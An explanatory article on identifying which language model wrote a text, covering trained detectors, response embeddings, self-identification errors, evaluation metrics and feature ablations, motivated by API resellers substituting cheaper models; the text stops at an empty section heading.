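# Identifying a language model from its outputs: trained detectors and averaged response embeddings

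## The problem of naming a model from its outputs

Given the same prompts, large language models tend to choose different words, lay out their answers differently and decline different requests. These habits are often regular enough to show which model produced a text. Researchers call methods that use them LLM fingerprinting, or model identification. One approach trains a classifier on texts labelled with the model that wrote them. Another turns each response into a list of numbers, then averages or otherwise combines the lists into a compact description of the model. Both need only text from the model, so people who cannot inspect the model itself can use them.

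A company may pay the GPT-5 price to send prompts to a seller's API, the interface through which programs submit prompts and receive text. Nothing in the replies certifies which model produced them, so the seller could run a cheaper model and keep the difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined resellers that offer well-known models at a discount or in countries the developers do not serve. It tested 24 endpoints (each is one model offered by one seller) from three resellers. On 11 of them, the replies most resembled a model other than the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 were closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, studies providers that send only a fraction of requests to a substitute model, which no single reply would reveal.

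The company in this example has black-box access to the suspect model, the unknown model that produces the replies. It can send queries and read the replies, but it can't see the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or internal states. A source model, here GPT-5, is a known model that the auditor wants to compare with the suspect, to test whether the suspect is that model or descends from it. The candidate set is the list of known models a method can choose from. A fingerprint is a compact description of a model's natural behaviour, computed from its outputs without altering the model. The black-box limit applies only to the suspect. An auditor may have a full copy of the source model, and *API-TAIL* requires one because it runs the claimed model locally to measure how surprising each purchased reply would be coming from that model.

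A model is hard to identify from its outputs because they also depend on how its operator has set it up. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) uses the term prompting configuration for everything the operator adds to the model, including the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message), the sampling settings that control how random the choice of words is, and surrounding software such as document retrieval. An outsider usually knows none of these details, so a good fingerprint has to change with the model but not with the configuration.

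### Identification, verification and lineage

Identification means determining which model on a list produced a set of replies. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool that does this for 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. A method that must choose from the list will name a model on it even when the true model is missing.

In verification, the auditor decides whether the suspect is the model the seller claims, without having to name any substitute. *API-TAIL* points out that providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, mostly without documenting them, so the same model can have many legitimate deployments. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference deployment therefore risks accusing an honest seller who has only changed a setting.

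Identification and verification can give different answers for the same endpoint. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap for identification and Model Equality Testing, a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution, for verification. LLMmap matched one reseller's GPT-5 endpoint to GPT-5. The endpoint passed the equality test on competition mathematics but failed it on graduate-level science questions. The match and the failure could both be correct, since the endpoint could be running GPT-5 with unusual settings that make its outputs differ from the official service's.

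Some endpoints also matched a more expensive model than the one advertised. One sold as GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A provider trying to cheat customers would more likely substitute a cheaper model, so confusion between related models seems at least as likely as substitution. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as support for a claim about the hidden model, not as proof.

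A lineage test checks whether the suspect descends from the source model. Suppose a firm downloads Llama 3.1, trains it further on its own data and sells it under a new name. Verification should fail because the suspect is not Llama 3.1 as released, but it is still a derivative, a model made from another model's weights. In *SoK*, a survey of fingerprinting for copyright disputes, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) count one model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters, and with them its behaviour. Under that definition, a model trained from scratch on another model's answers is not a derivative, even if it sounds very similar.

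### Asking the model its name

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it which model it is, but the answer can be wrong. Pasquini and colleagues recorded several wrong answers: GPT-3 from SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, GPT-4 from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, and DeepMind, which belongs to Google, from Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

They give three reasons why the method fails. First, few of the models they tested could give their name or origin at all, and those that could usually gave only the family. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. Second, an operator can write any name into the system prompt, and the model will repeat it. Third, many models were trained on text written by other models, typically OpenAI's, and acquired the name along with the style.

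Those models are now old, and newer ones do better on average. A post on the forum LessWrong, *who do llms self identify as*, reports a sweep of 190 models with eight short questions in eight languages, each sampled five times with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but with 320 answers per model, even a low error rate can produce one wrong name. The median model erred in under 1% of its answers. Wrong names made up about 8% of all answers, so a minority of models must account for most of them. When certain versions of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time. The language of the prompt also matters. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave a wrong name only on Chinese prompts. An earlier sweep of 102 models, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, found 38 that named another model at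 least once, but it made only 56 calls per model, so comparing the two shares can't show a trend.

Indirect questions produce far more errors. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models by hiding the identity question inside stories, puzzles and images. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. Successive versions of the same model differed sharply, with the rate falling from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that stronger identity training caused these drops but did not test that.

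Even a correct family name does not tell the renter which model they are using. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, again with no system prompt. They named the right family but not the tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or the version. A seller could save money by selling a small model under the name of a larger one in the same family, and the renter could not detect this from the family name. In ordinary chat products the system prompt supplies the full name, but a dishonest seller controls that prompt and could put a false name in it.

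A model's wrong answer about its own identity can still help identify it. Phi-3-mini calls itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers Phi, so the mistake helps tell the two apart. The auditor can use the reply as one more sample of behaviour without believing it.

### Comparing texts as vectors

To compare behaviour, a program needs to measure how similar two texts are. The first step is to convert each text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, using a text-embedding model. The model gives similar vectors to texts with similar content and style. The vector for a response is its response embedding. The embedding model that Pasquini and colleagues use returns 1,024 numbers per text.

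Two numbers are enough for a picture. Treat each vector as an arrow drawn from the centre of a sheet of graph paper. Response A points to (3, 4), response B to (4, 3) and response C to (4, −3). A and B point in nearly the same direction, about 16 degrees apart, while A and C stand at a right angle. Cosine similarity puts a number on this. Multiply the matching coordinates, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

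cosine(A, B) = (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96

cosine(A, C) = (3×4 + 4×(−3)) / (5×5) = 0/25 = 0

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at a right angle and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect it, so an arrow to (6, 8) has a cosine similarity of 1 with A. The arithmetic is the same with 1,024 coordinates, although the arrows can no longer be drawn. Some methods instead measure the straight-line distance between the arrow tips, as Zhang and colleagues did with their resellers.

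Two responses can have very similar embeddings even if different models wrote them, because embeddings depend strongly on subject matter. Two models' explanations of photosynthesis will be close together, probably closer than one model's explanations of photosynthesis and tax law. Auditors therefore usually ask every model the same questions, so that more of the difference between responses comes from the models rather than the topic.

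### Measuring how well a method works

Most methods score a pair of models, a suspect and a source. A pair is true if the suspect is the source model, or descends from it when the test concerns lineage, and false if the two are unrelated. The auditor sets a threshold and declares a match for every pair that scores above it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of false pairs that are declared matches, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true pairs that are.

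Suppose three true pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false pairs score 0.7 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, the method accepts one of the two false pairs, an FPR of 50%, and two of the three true pairs, a TPR of 67%. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores above a randomly chosen false pair, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this example, the true pair scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

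An accuser cares most about performance at strict thresholds, which is why TPR is reported at 1% FPR. Suppose a test has 1,000 false pairs and 50 true ones, and the threshold is set so that only 10 false pairs pass. If 15 true pairs also pass, TPR at 1% FPR is 30%.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Shao and colleagues built a benchmark, LeaFBench, that pairs 13 source models with 149 suspects and tests whether a method can tell if the suspect is derived from the source. TRAP, which searches for unusual prompts that make the source model give a chosen answer, reached an AUC of 0.712, against 0.654 for Model Equality Testing. But at a 1% false positive rate, TRAP caught 22.7% of true pairs and Model Equality Testing caught 35.6%. Plain accuracy is misleading here. Model Equality Testing scored 89.2%, but the suspects come from seven families, so a method that always answered "unrelated"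 would score about 86% if the families are of similar size.

Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high. If an auditor screened 1,000 unrelated models and 20 real derivatives with a method that catches 35.6% of true pairs at that rate, the method would flag about seven derivatives and ten unrelated models, so most of the accusations would be false.

### Watermarks, weights and human-or-machine detectors

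A watermark is a signal that someone plants in a model or its text and later checks with a secret key, whereas a fingerprint relies on traits the model already has. Researchers sometimes call a watermark a fingerprint. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, give the example of "instructional fingerprinting", which trains a model to give set replies to secret trigger phrases and is therefore a watermark by their definition. The practical difference is that an owner has to plant a watermark before release.

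Weight-based methods compare models' weights directly and are much more accurate when an auditor has access to those weights. On LeaFBench, the two best, HuRef and PDF, reached AUCs of 0.994 and 0.995 and caught 94.3% and 99.2% of true pairs at a 1% false positive rate, far above any output-only method. The company renting GPT-5 cannot use these methods because the seller never shares the weights.

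Detectors that separate human from machine text are built for a different task, since a machine wrote every candidate text here. Their statistics also transfer poorly. *API-TAIL* adapted three of them to catch a provider that swaps 10% of its answers, with 200 requests per audit, and none flagged the provider in more than 13% of audits. The paper's own method flagged the same substitutes in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and the request settings.

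## Detectors trained on labelled generations

To build a detector that tells models apart, an auditor queries every model in the candidate set, labels each response with the model that wrote it, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the text. Uchendu and colleagues called this problem "authorship attribution for neural text generation" in 2020, a name that echoes the study of disputed human writings. A year later they released TuringBench, a benchmark built on a fixed set of text generators.

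### The training pipeline

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, ran the standard version of the procedure on five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They sent all five the same prompts from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues and instructions, and gathered 11,000 responses from each. They trained the detector on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the other 1,000.

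The shared prompts keep the classifier from relying on topic. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further by keeping a prompt only if all five of its models answer it with usable text of about 90 to 220 words, so the data contain the same number of texts from every model, written in response to the same prompts. It also puts all the responses to a given prompt in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier is tested only on prompts that were not used in training.

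The next step turns each response into a list of numbers, h. These can be counts of particular words, or they can be a response embedding. A final layer multiplies h by a table of learned weights, W, and adds a learned constant, b, for each candidate. The result is one score per candidate:

z = W h + b

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1. With K candidates, the probability of candidate k is

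p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a detector gives a text scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate models, A, B and C. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the detector picks A.

Before training, W and b are arbitrary and so are the probabilities. Training adjusts them to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over the n training texts, of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true author:

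loss = −(1/n) × [log p(author of text 1) + … + log p(author of text n)]

If A wrote the example text, the text adds −log 0.67, or about 0.41, to the loss. If C wrote it, the text adds −log 0.09, or about 2.41, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is that candidate's probability, with 1 subtracted for the true author. If C wrote the text, the slopes are 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91. A training step moves the scores against these slopes, so it lowers A's score, lowers B's by less and raises C's. After many such steps, the scores depend on the features of h that distinguish the candidates.

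For a new text, the detector predicts the candidate with the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of test texts it classifies correctly. With five equally common candidates, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

### Counting words and grammar

Counting takes less compute than any other way to get h. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive items. The items are characters, words or part-of-speech tags. "The cat sat" contains two word 2-grams, "the cat" and "cat sat", and its part-of-speech tags are article, noun, verb. The runs are between two and five items long (the paper's main text and appendix give slightly different ranges), and the classifier uses at most 2,000 features for each kind of item.

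The classifier is a set of 90 boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the counts, such as whether a certain character sequence appears more than twice, and then adjusts the scores. The trees are trained one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones.

McGovern and colleagues tested this on published collections of human and machine text. The average F1 score was 0.940 when the choices were a human, ChatGPT and Flan-T5 (a Google model), and 0.911 when Claude replaced Flan-T5. F1 combines the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. These results are good, but this was an easy version of the problem because each test included only two models, and the collections contained nothing from GPT-4.

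In another experiment, they trained classifiers to separate one model's text from human text. The share of machine texts caught fell by an average of 0.01 when the test text came from a model of the same family but covered an unfamiliar subject, and by 0.62 when it came from a different family but covered familiar subjects. The classifiers had therefore mostly learned how one family writes, rather than features of machine text in general. Classifiers based on counts do not always transfer to new subjects this well. Average F1 on HC3, a collection of ChatGPT and human answers to questions, dropped from 0.985 to 0.818 when the classifier had no training text from the test's subject area.

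Sun and colleagues compared a simple classifier with a neural network on the same five chat models. The simple classifier counts single words and word pairs, gives less weight to those that appear in many texts, and feeds the result directly into a linear layer with a softmax. It reached 85.5% accuracy. A fine-tuned neural network reached 95.1% on the same responses with punctuation and formatting removed, making about two-thirds fewer errors. The advantage of the simple classifier is that anyone can read its weights and see which phrases decided the answer.

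### Fine-tuning an embedding model

For their main results, Sun and colleagues started from LLM2vec, a text-embedding model made from a large language model. It takes the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of a response, produces a vector for each, and averages the vectors into one. That vector then passes through a linear layer and a softmax.

Fine-tuning changes the embedding model as well as the final layer, which makes the vectors depend less on subject matter. Two responses by Claude on different subjects can have vectors that start far apart, and training moves them closer together because that lowers the loss.

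With this design, accuracy was 97.1% for telling all five chat models apart and between 97.2% and 99.9% for telling any two apart. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on four small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Accuracy was 96.3% for the instruction-tuned versions, which their developers had trained to answer requests, and 87.3% for the base versions, which only continue a piece of text. Chance is 25% for both.

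Instruction tuning may give models much of their distinctive style, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The instruction-tuned models answered UltraChat prompts and always chose the most likely next token, while the base models continued web pages with some randomness and a penalty on repeated words. Most of the difficulty in telling base models apart also came from one pair. Base Llama and base Qwen could be told apart only 81.7% of the time, while every other pair of base models exceeded 95%.

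The choice of embedding model matters, as Sun and colleagues found when they swapped in four older language models:

| Accuracy (%) | ELMo | BERT | T5 | GPT-2 | LLM2vec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five chat models | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 97.1 |
| Four instruction-tuned models | 91.0 | 91.5 | 89.8 | 92.3 | 96.3 |
| Four base models | 69.8 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 80.2 | 87.3 |

All five encoders do well on chat models. Even GPT-2, from 2019, misclassifies only 8% of texts, and LLM2vec misclassifies 3%. The encoders differ most on base models, where the stylistic cues are presumably weaker.

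Accuracy also improved with more training data, but levelled off at about 10,000 texts. With only 10 training samples, the detector identified 40.3% of texts from the instruction-tuned models. The paper gives the chance level as 20%, but with four candidates it is 25%.

Detectors can also work on short texts. When Sun and colleagues kept only the first token of each response, accuracy was still about 50% for both the chat and the instruction-tuned models, because models tend to start with different words. Accuracy rose with more text and levelled off beyond 256 tokens, roughly 200 English words.

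### Do detectors work on new prompts?

A detector trained on five models' responses to UltraChat questions might not work on responses to other prompts. To check, Sun and colleagues collected responses from the instruction-tuned models to three more sets of prompts. Cosmopedia consists of requests for synthetic training text, and LmsysChat and WildChat contain real conversations with chatbots. They trained one detector on each of the four sets and tested each detector on all four. The columns below give the training set and the rows give the test set, with accuracy in percent.

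| Tested on | UltraChat | Cosmopedia | LmsysChat | WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraChat | 96.3 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| Cosmopedia | 98.9 | 99.8 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| LmsysChat | 89.9 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| WildChat | 92.4 | 94.9 | 92.0 | 95.7 |

The numbers vary by at most 3.7 points within a row and much more within a column, so performance depends little on the training prompts and a good deal on the prompts used to generate the test texts. Some prompts bring out more of a model's habits than others. The UltraChat detector, for example, did better on Cosmopedia than on UltraChat itself.

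These results are encouraging, but the test was easy because it used only four candidate models, each from a different developer, and prompts that people might plausibly give a chatbot. FDLLM, a detector with more candidate models and more unusual training data, transferred much worse.

### FDLLM and twenty candidates

For *FDLLM*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 90,000 texts, half in English and half in Chinese, from 20 models. Twelve were proprietary, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and eight were open. They built each prompt around three randomly drawn seed terms to vary the subject matter.

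Their detector adapts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Changing all seven billion or so weights of such a model takes a lot of memory. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

adapted W = W + (α/r) × A B

W is a d × k matrix, A is d × r, and B is r × k. Training changes only A and B, and α is a fixed number that sets the size of the correction. If W is 3,584 × 3,584, it holds about 12.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 115,000 when r is 16. The adapted model turns a text into a vector, and a linear layer with a softmax picks one of the 20 candidates, as in the general procedure.

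Sun and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune LLM2vec, so the two designs are fairly similar. The main differences are that Fu and colleagues started from a chat model rather than an embedding model, and trained on more candidates and two languages.

FDLLM named the right model for 96.56% of test texts, where guessing would get 5%. The best older detector that Fu and colleagues retrained on the same data got 74.58%, and simple statistics such as the average probability of each word got about 10%. The starting model made some difference, but a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights still reached 88.4%. Most of the confusion was between close relatives, such as GLM4 and GLM4-Flash, although FDLLM also often mistook DeepSeek for GPT-4o. The 96.56% is probably near the top of what the method achieves, because in a separate experiment on training-set size it scored 90.4% with all the data and 92.7%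 with half of it.

The accuracy fell to 50.25% when Fu and colleagues tested FDLLM on answers to questions from Quora. When they instead trained only on the Quora answers and tested on the main collection, the F1 score averaged over the models was 19.43%. This was harder than the transfer test by Sun and colleagues, partly because there were five times as many candidate models, some of them very similar to each other, and the Chinese questions were machine translations. Fu and colleagues add that different models tend to give very similar answers to popular questions. Training on prompts made from random seed terms also seems likely to prepare a detector poorly for ordinary prompts.

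FDLLM can identify new models only after further training on text they generated. Fu and colleagues reserved spare outputs in the final layer and continued training with samples from four newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Accuracy on these four averaged 95.6%, and each update took under 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The paper calls the models "unseen", but they were absent only from the original training. Fu and colleagues had 50 samples for each new model, so the accuracy was measured on very few texts.

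### Sampling temperature

Operators can change a model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of five temperatures had produced a Llama 3.1 text, and it was right only 37.9% of the time, against 20% by chance. This suggests that temperature is harder to detect from a text than the choice of model.

A change in sampling temperature can make a detector less accurate if it was trained at only one setting. Ko and colleagues retrained Sun and colleagues' detector on news articles by seven small open models, taken from the public benchmark OpenTuringBench. It scored 89.9% under the original conditions and 70.2% on text generated at higher temperatures. The remedy is to train on text from several temperatures. Fu and colleagues used temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and with their full training set, accuracy at the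 lowest and highest temperatures differed by less than two percentage points.

### Results on newer models

The models in these experiments are mostly from 2024 or earlier, and developers have replaced nearly all of them. Results from 2026 show little sign that newer models from different developers are harder to tell apart, even though models increasingly learn from each other's output.

Ko and colleagues trained a detector, using Sun and colleagues' design, on about 30,000 short texts from each of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small and Llama 3 70B. The detector identified the correct model family for 99.56% of new texts of the same kinds. When they switched to patents and forum questions, which were not in the training data, and gave the models a new system prompt, its accuracy was still 95.04%.

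Model updates reduced accuracy far more. Ko and colleagues tested the unchanged detector on later versions from each family, such as GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 in place of GPT-5. Although the detector only had to identify the family, accuracy fell to 71.98%, and to 65.27% when the subjects and system prompt also changed. A detector that an auditor trains once and never updates will therefore go out of date, even if the list of companies stays the same.

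Ko and colleagues propose a different kind of detector, ATLAS, that copes better with this. The designs so far learn to answer "which model wrote this text?" directly. ATLAS learns to imitate each family's writing, with a separate LoRA correction to Qwen2.5-7B for each one. Given a new text, it checks how probable every token is under each imitation. The score of family k for one token is the product, over every other family j, of

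min(p_k / p_j, 1)

where p_k and p_j are the probabilities that the two imitations give the token. The score is 1 if no other family makes the token more probable, and lower otherwise. ATLAS averages the scores over all the tokens, and also over several versions of the formula that soften the differences, and names the family with the highest average.

The cap at 1 keeps a few unusual tokens from determining the result. Suppose the GPT imitation gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the Claude imitation gives it 0.2. GPT scores 1 and Claude scores 0.5. If the Claude imitation gave the token 0.0001 instead, Claude would score almost 0, and the token would count about twice as much against Claude as it did at 0.2. Summing log probabilities, the usual approach, would make it count twelve times as much. In one ablation, the capped scores raised accuracy on later versions from 78.24% to 82.79%.

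In the main comparison, ATLAS scored 84.30% on later versions, up from 71.98%, and 74.27% when everything changed, up from 65.27%. In the latter case, it still assigned about one text in four to the wrong family. ATLAS also needs less data. With 1,000 training texts per family, it scored 80.10% on later versions, higher than any older design scored with 30,000.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports lower accuracy. Its best standard detector identified the right model 81.41% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing, from eight candidates that included Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. The study had only 799 prompts, so each detector learned from roughly 640 texts per model, and the detectors used fixed features with a simple linear classifier instead of a fine-tuned encoder. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that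 current models have become harder to distinguish.

Their detector's success depended heavily on the task. They trained it on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, and it averaged 75.52% over the four possible choices of test set. For one test set, they broke the results down by type of request. The detector identified 95.31% of responses to requests for an argument or advice and 87.81% of creative pieces, but only 39.38% when the model had to combine given sources and 35.94% when it had to rewrite a given text. In a rewrite, the original text determines much of the output, so there is less for a detector to find. This may partly explain why the rows in Sun and colleagues' transfer table differ so much.

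### Asking a frontier model instead

Identifying a model no longer requires training a detector. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed five language models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without giving examples or a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers.

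Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which is as accurate as a trained detector choosing from a short list of candidates. Its accuracy was only 35.1% for the other eight developers and 59.9% overall. It named the exact model for only 10.7% of texts, and its accuracy depended mostly on when the model was released. It was right 64% of the time for three models released before mid-2025, but only once in 1,792 texts for models released in 2026.

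A frontier model can recognise only styles that appear in its training data, which contains little text by new models. With a trained detector, someone can query a new model on the day of its release, collect a few thousand responses and train the detector to recognise it. Labelled examples are therefore still worth collecting for an auditor who needs to know whether an endpoint runs this month's model or last year's.

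### What the accuracy measures

Sun and colleagues' detector identified which of five known models wrote a text with 97.1% accuracy, or about one error in 34 texts. Each model wrote a fifth of the test texts, answering the same kind of prompts as in training, through its developer's own service with default settings. The figure measures how separable these five models are from one another under these conditions, and isn't a property of any single model.

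A detector's accuracy depends on the list of candidate models, even when the method is the same. Among the small instruction-tuned models, accuracy was 99.9% for every pair that included Gemma and 96.1% for Qwen and Mistral. With four sizes of Qwen2.5 as the candidates, it was 59.8%. Choosing candidates that have little in common can therefore raise a detector's accuracy, and two published accuracies are comparable only if their candidate lists are comparable.

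The condition about prompts is easier to meet in some uses than in others. A company checking a reseller can send the same prompts it used to train the detector, and can pick ones that leave the model plenty of freedom in how it answers. Someone who finds an anonymous article online does not know what the prompt was, or whether the model was rewriting a human draft.

If a detector is trained on equal numbers of texts from each model, its probabilities in effect include the assumption that every candidate is equally likely before the text is considered. If the real shares are different and the probabilities are otherwise reliable, the auditor can correct them by multiplying each one by the candidate's real share and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a detector with two candidates gives Claude 0.9 and GPT-4o 0.1 for some text, but 95% of the texts in this setting come from GPT-4o.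 The products are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for Claude and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for GPT-4o. After rescaling, GPT-4o is the more likely author, with a probability of 0.68 against 0.32 for Claude.

No correction of this kind helps if the true author is missing from the list of candidates. The softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the listed candidates, and one of them can receive a probability close to 1.

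## Which features of a text reveal the model

A detector can identify the right model 97% of the time without anyone knowing which features of the text it uses. To find out, researchers remove one kind of feature from every response, train a new detector on what is left, and measure how much accuracy falls. They can also keep only one kind of feature.

The results of the two tests can seem to conflict. Suppose one model nearly always opens with "Certainly" and puts its key points in bold, and no other candidate does either. A detector could recognise the model from either habit, so removing one would barely reduce its accuracy. A small loss therefore means that other cues can replace the missing one, but the missing cue may still be very informative. For the same reason, adding up the losses from removing each cue separately doesn't give the loss from removing them all together.

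Sun and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their five chat models, four instruction-tuned models and four base models:

| Accuracy (%) | Chat | Instruction-tuned | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Special characters removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| Special characters removed, words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Special characters removed, letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
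| Only markdown kept | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarized | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Chance | 20 | 25 | 25 |

The paper gives a slightly higher starting point for the chat models, 97.8%, in the three rewriting tests.

### Words and phrases

Removing special characters (punctuation, formatting symbols and extra spaces) lowers the chat-model detector's accuracy by only two points. Shuffling the remaining words then destroys the grammar, leaving only which words appear and how often. Accuracy is still 88.9%, close to the 85.5% reached by the simple classifier based on word counts.

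Shuffling the letters lowers accuracy to 39.1%. The models all write English, so their letter frequencies are similar. The detector still does better than chance, possibly because shuffling doesn't change the length of a response.

Models differ in how often they use even very common words. Claude uses "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models, perhaps partly because short list items need fewer of these words. Differences in wording can also be measured without a detector. Two responses to the same prompt have an average ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.660 if the same model wrote both and 0.499 if different models did.

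The weights of the word-count classifier show which phrases count most towards each model. For ChatGPT they include "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and for Claude "here", "according to" and "based on". Claude often begins by referring to the user's material ("based on the text"), while ChatGPT often opens with "certainly" or "below is". Among the instruction-tuned models, Gemma's phrases include "let me" and "know if", presumably from offers of further help. For the base models, which have no such catchphrases, the top features are mostly ordinary words such as "the" and "you".

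These phrases are characteristic only in comparison with the other candidates. For example, "such as" points to ChatGPT among the chat models but to Llama among the instruction-tuned ones. The lists describe models from 2024 and are probably a poor guide to current versions, given how much accuracy Ko and colleagues' detector lost after model updates.

### Formatting

To test formatting alone, Sun and colleagues replaced the ordinary text with "xxx" and kept only the markdown, the symbols that mark headings, bold and italic text, lists and code blocks. The detector still identified 73.1% of responses from the chat models. Many of Claude's responses had no bold text or headings, whereas ChatGPT tended to put a bold title on each item of a numbered list. Gemini used more italics than the other chat models, and Gemma 2, also from Google, used more than the other instruction-tuned models.

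Formatting is thus a strong cue but not a necessary one, since removing it along with all punctuation lowers the detector's score by only two points. The base models use little markdown, and a detector given only markdown does poorly on them, but removing special characters lowers the score by 12 points. Their word choices are harder to tell apart, so the detector probably relies more on quirks of punctuation and spacing.

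An operator can also change the formatting by instructing the model. The detector's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% when the prompt asked the instruction-tuned models for plain text, and to 93.0% when it asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words. A seller therefore could not hide a model just by adding such an instruction if the auditor trains the detector on responses written under the same instruction.

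### Paraphrase, translation and summary

For the rewriting tests, GPT-4o mini paraphrased every response, translated it into Chinese or summarized it in one paragraph. Translation removes almost all of the original English wording, but the detector still identifies which chat model wrote the response 91.8% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that models also differ in the meaning of what they write. That must be partly true, because the detector is still 58.1% accurate on the one-paragraph summaries. Models presumably choose different facts and examples when answering the same question.

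But a translation usually preserves layout as well as meaning, so a list stays a list, with the same number of items in the same order. An experiment on web pages suggests that layout can matter a good deal after rewriting. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier to tell apart C4 and FineWeb, two collections of web text used to train language models. It was 87.4% accurate on the original pages. They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the pages with three different prompts and trained a new classifier on each version. Accuracy was 83.2% when the prompt asked for a sentence-by-sentence rewrite in the same format, 79.5% without that request, and 66.0% when it also discouraged line breaks and lists, so most of the loss came with the change in layout. The summaries in the test on chat models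 removed both layout and detail, so the classifier's lower accuracy on them could come from either.

All these detectors were trained on text rewritten in the same way as the test text. The 91.4% for paraphrases therefore shows that evidence of the source survives paraphrasing and that a detector trained on this paraphraser's output can find it. An existing detector might not work on text that someone else has paraphrased.

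*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports much larger drops in accuracy on passages about financial risk. Its word-count classifier identified which of seven models wrote a passage with 98.7% accuracy. Translating the passages into another language and back lowered this to 96.7%, paraphrasing lowered it to 53.1%, and rewriting in a different style lowered it to 29.0%. A neural classifier fell from 96.0% to 9.4% after the change of style, below the 14% expected from guessing. A classifier retrained on the restyled text would be unlikely to do worse than chance, so these classifiers had probably learned only from original passages. If so, this test is closer to the task of an auditor who receives an edited text without knowing its history. The same rewrites barely affected a classifier that separated machine text from one set of human texts, so a text can still be recognisable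 as machine-written after losing most signs of which model wrote it.

### Separating four kinds of evidence

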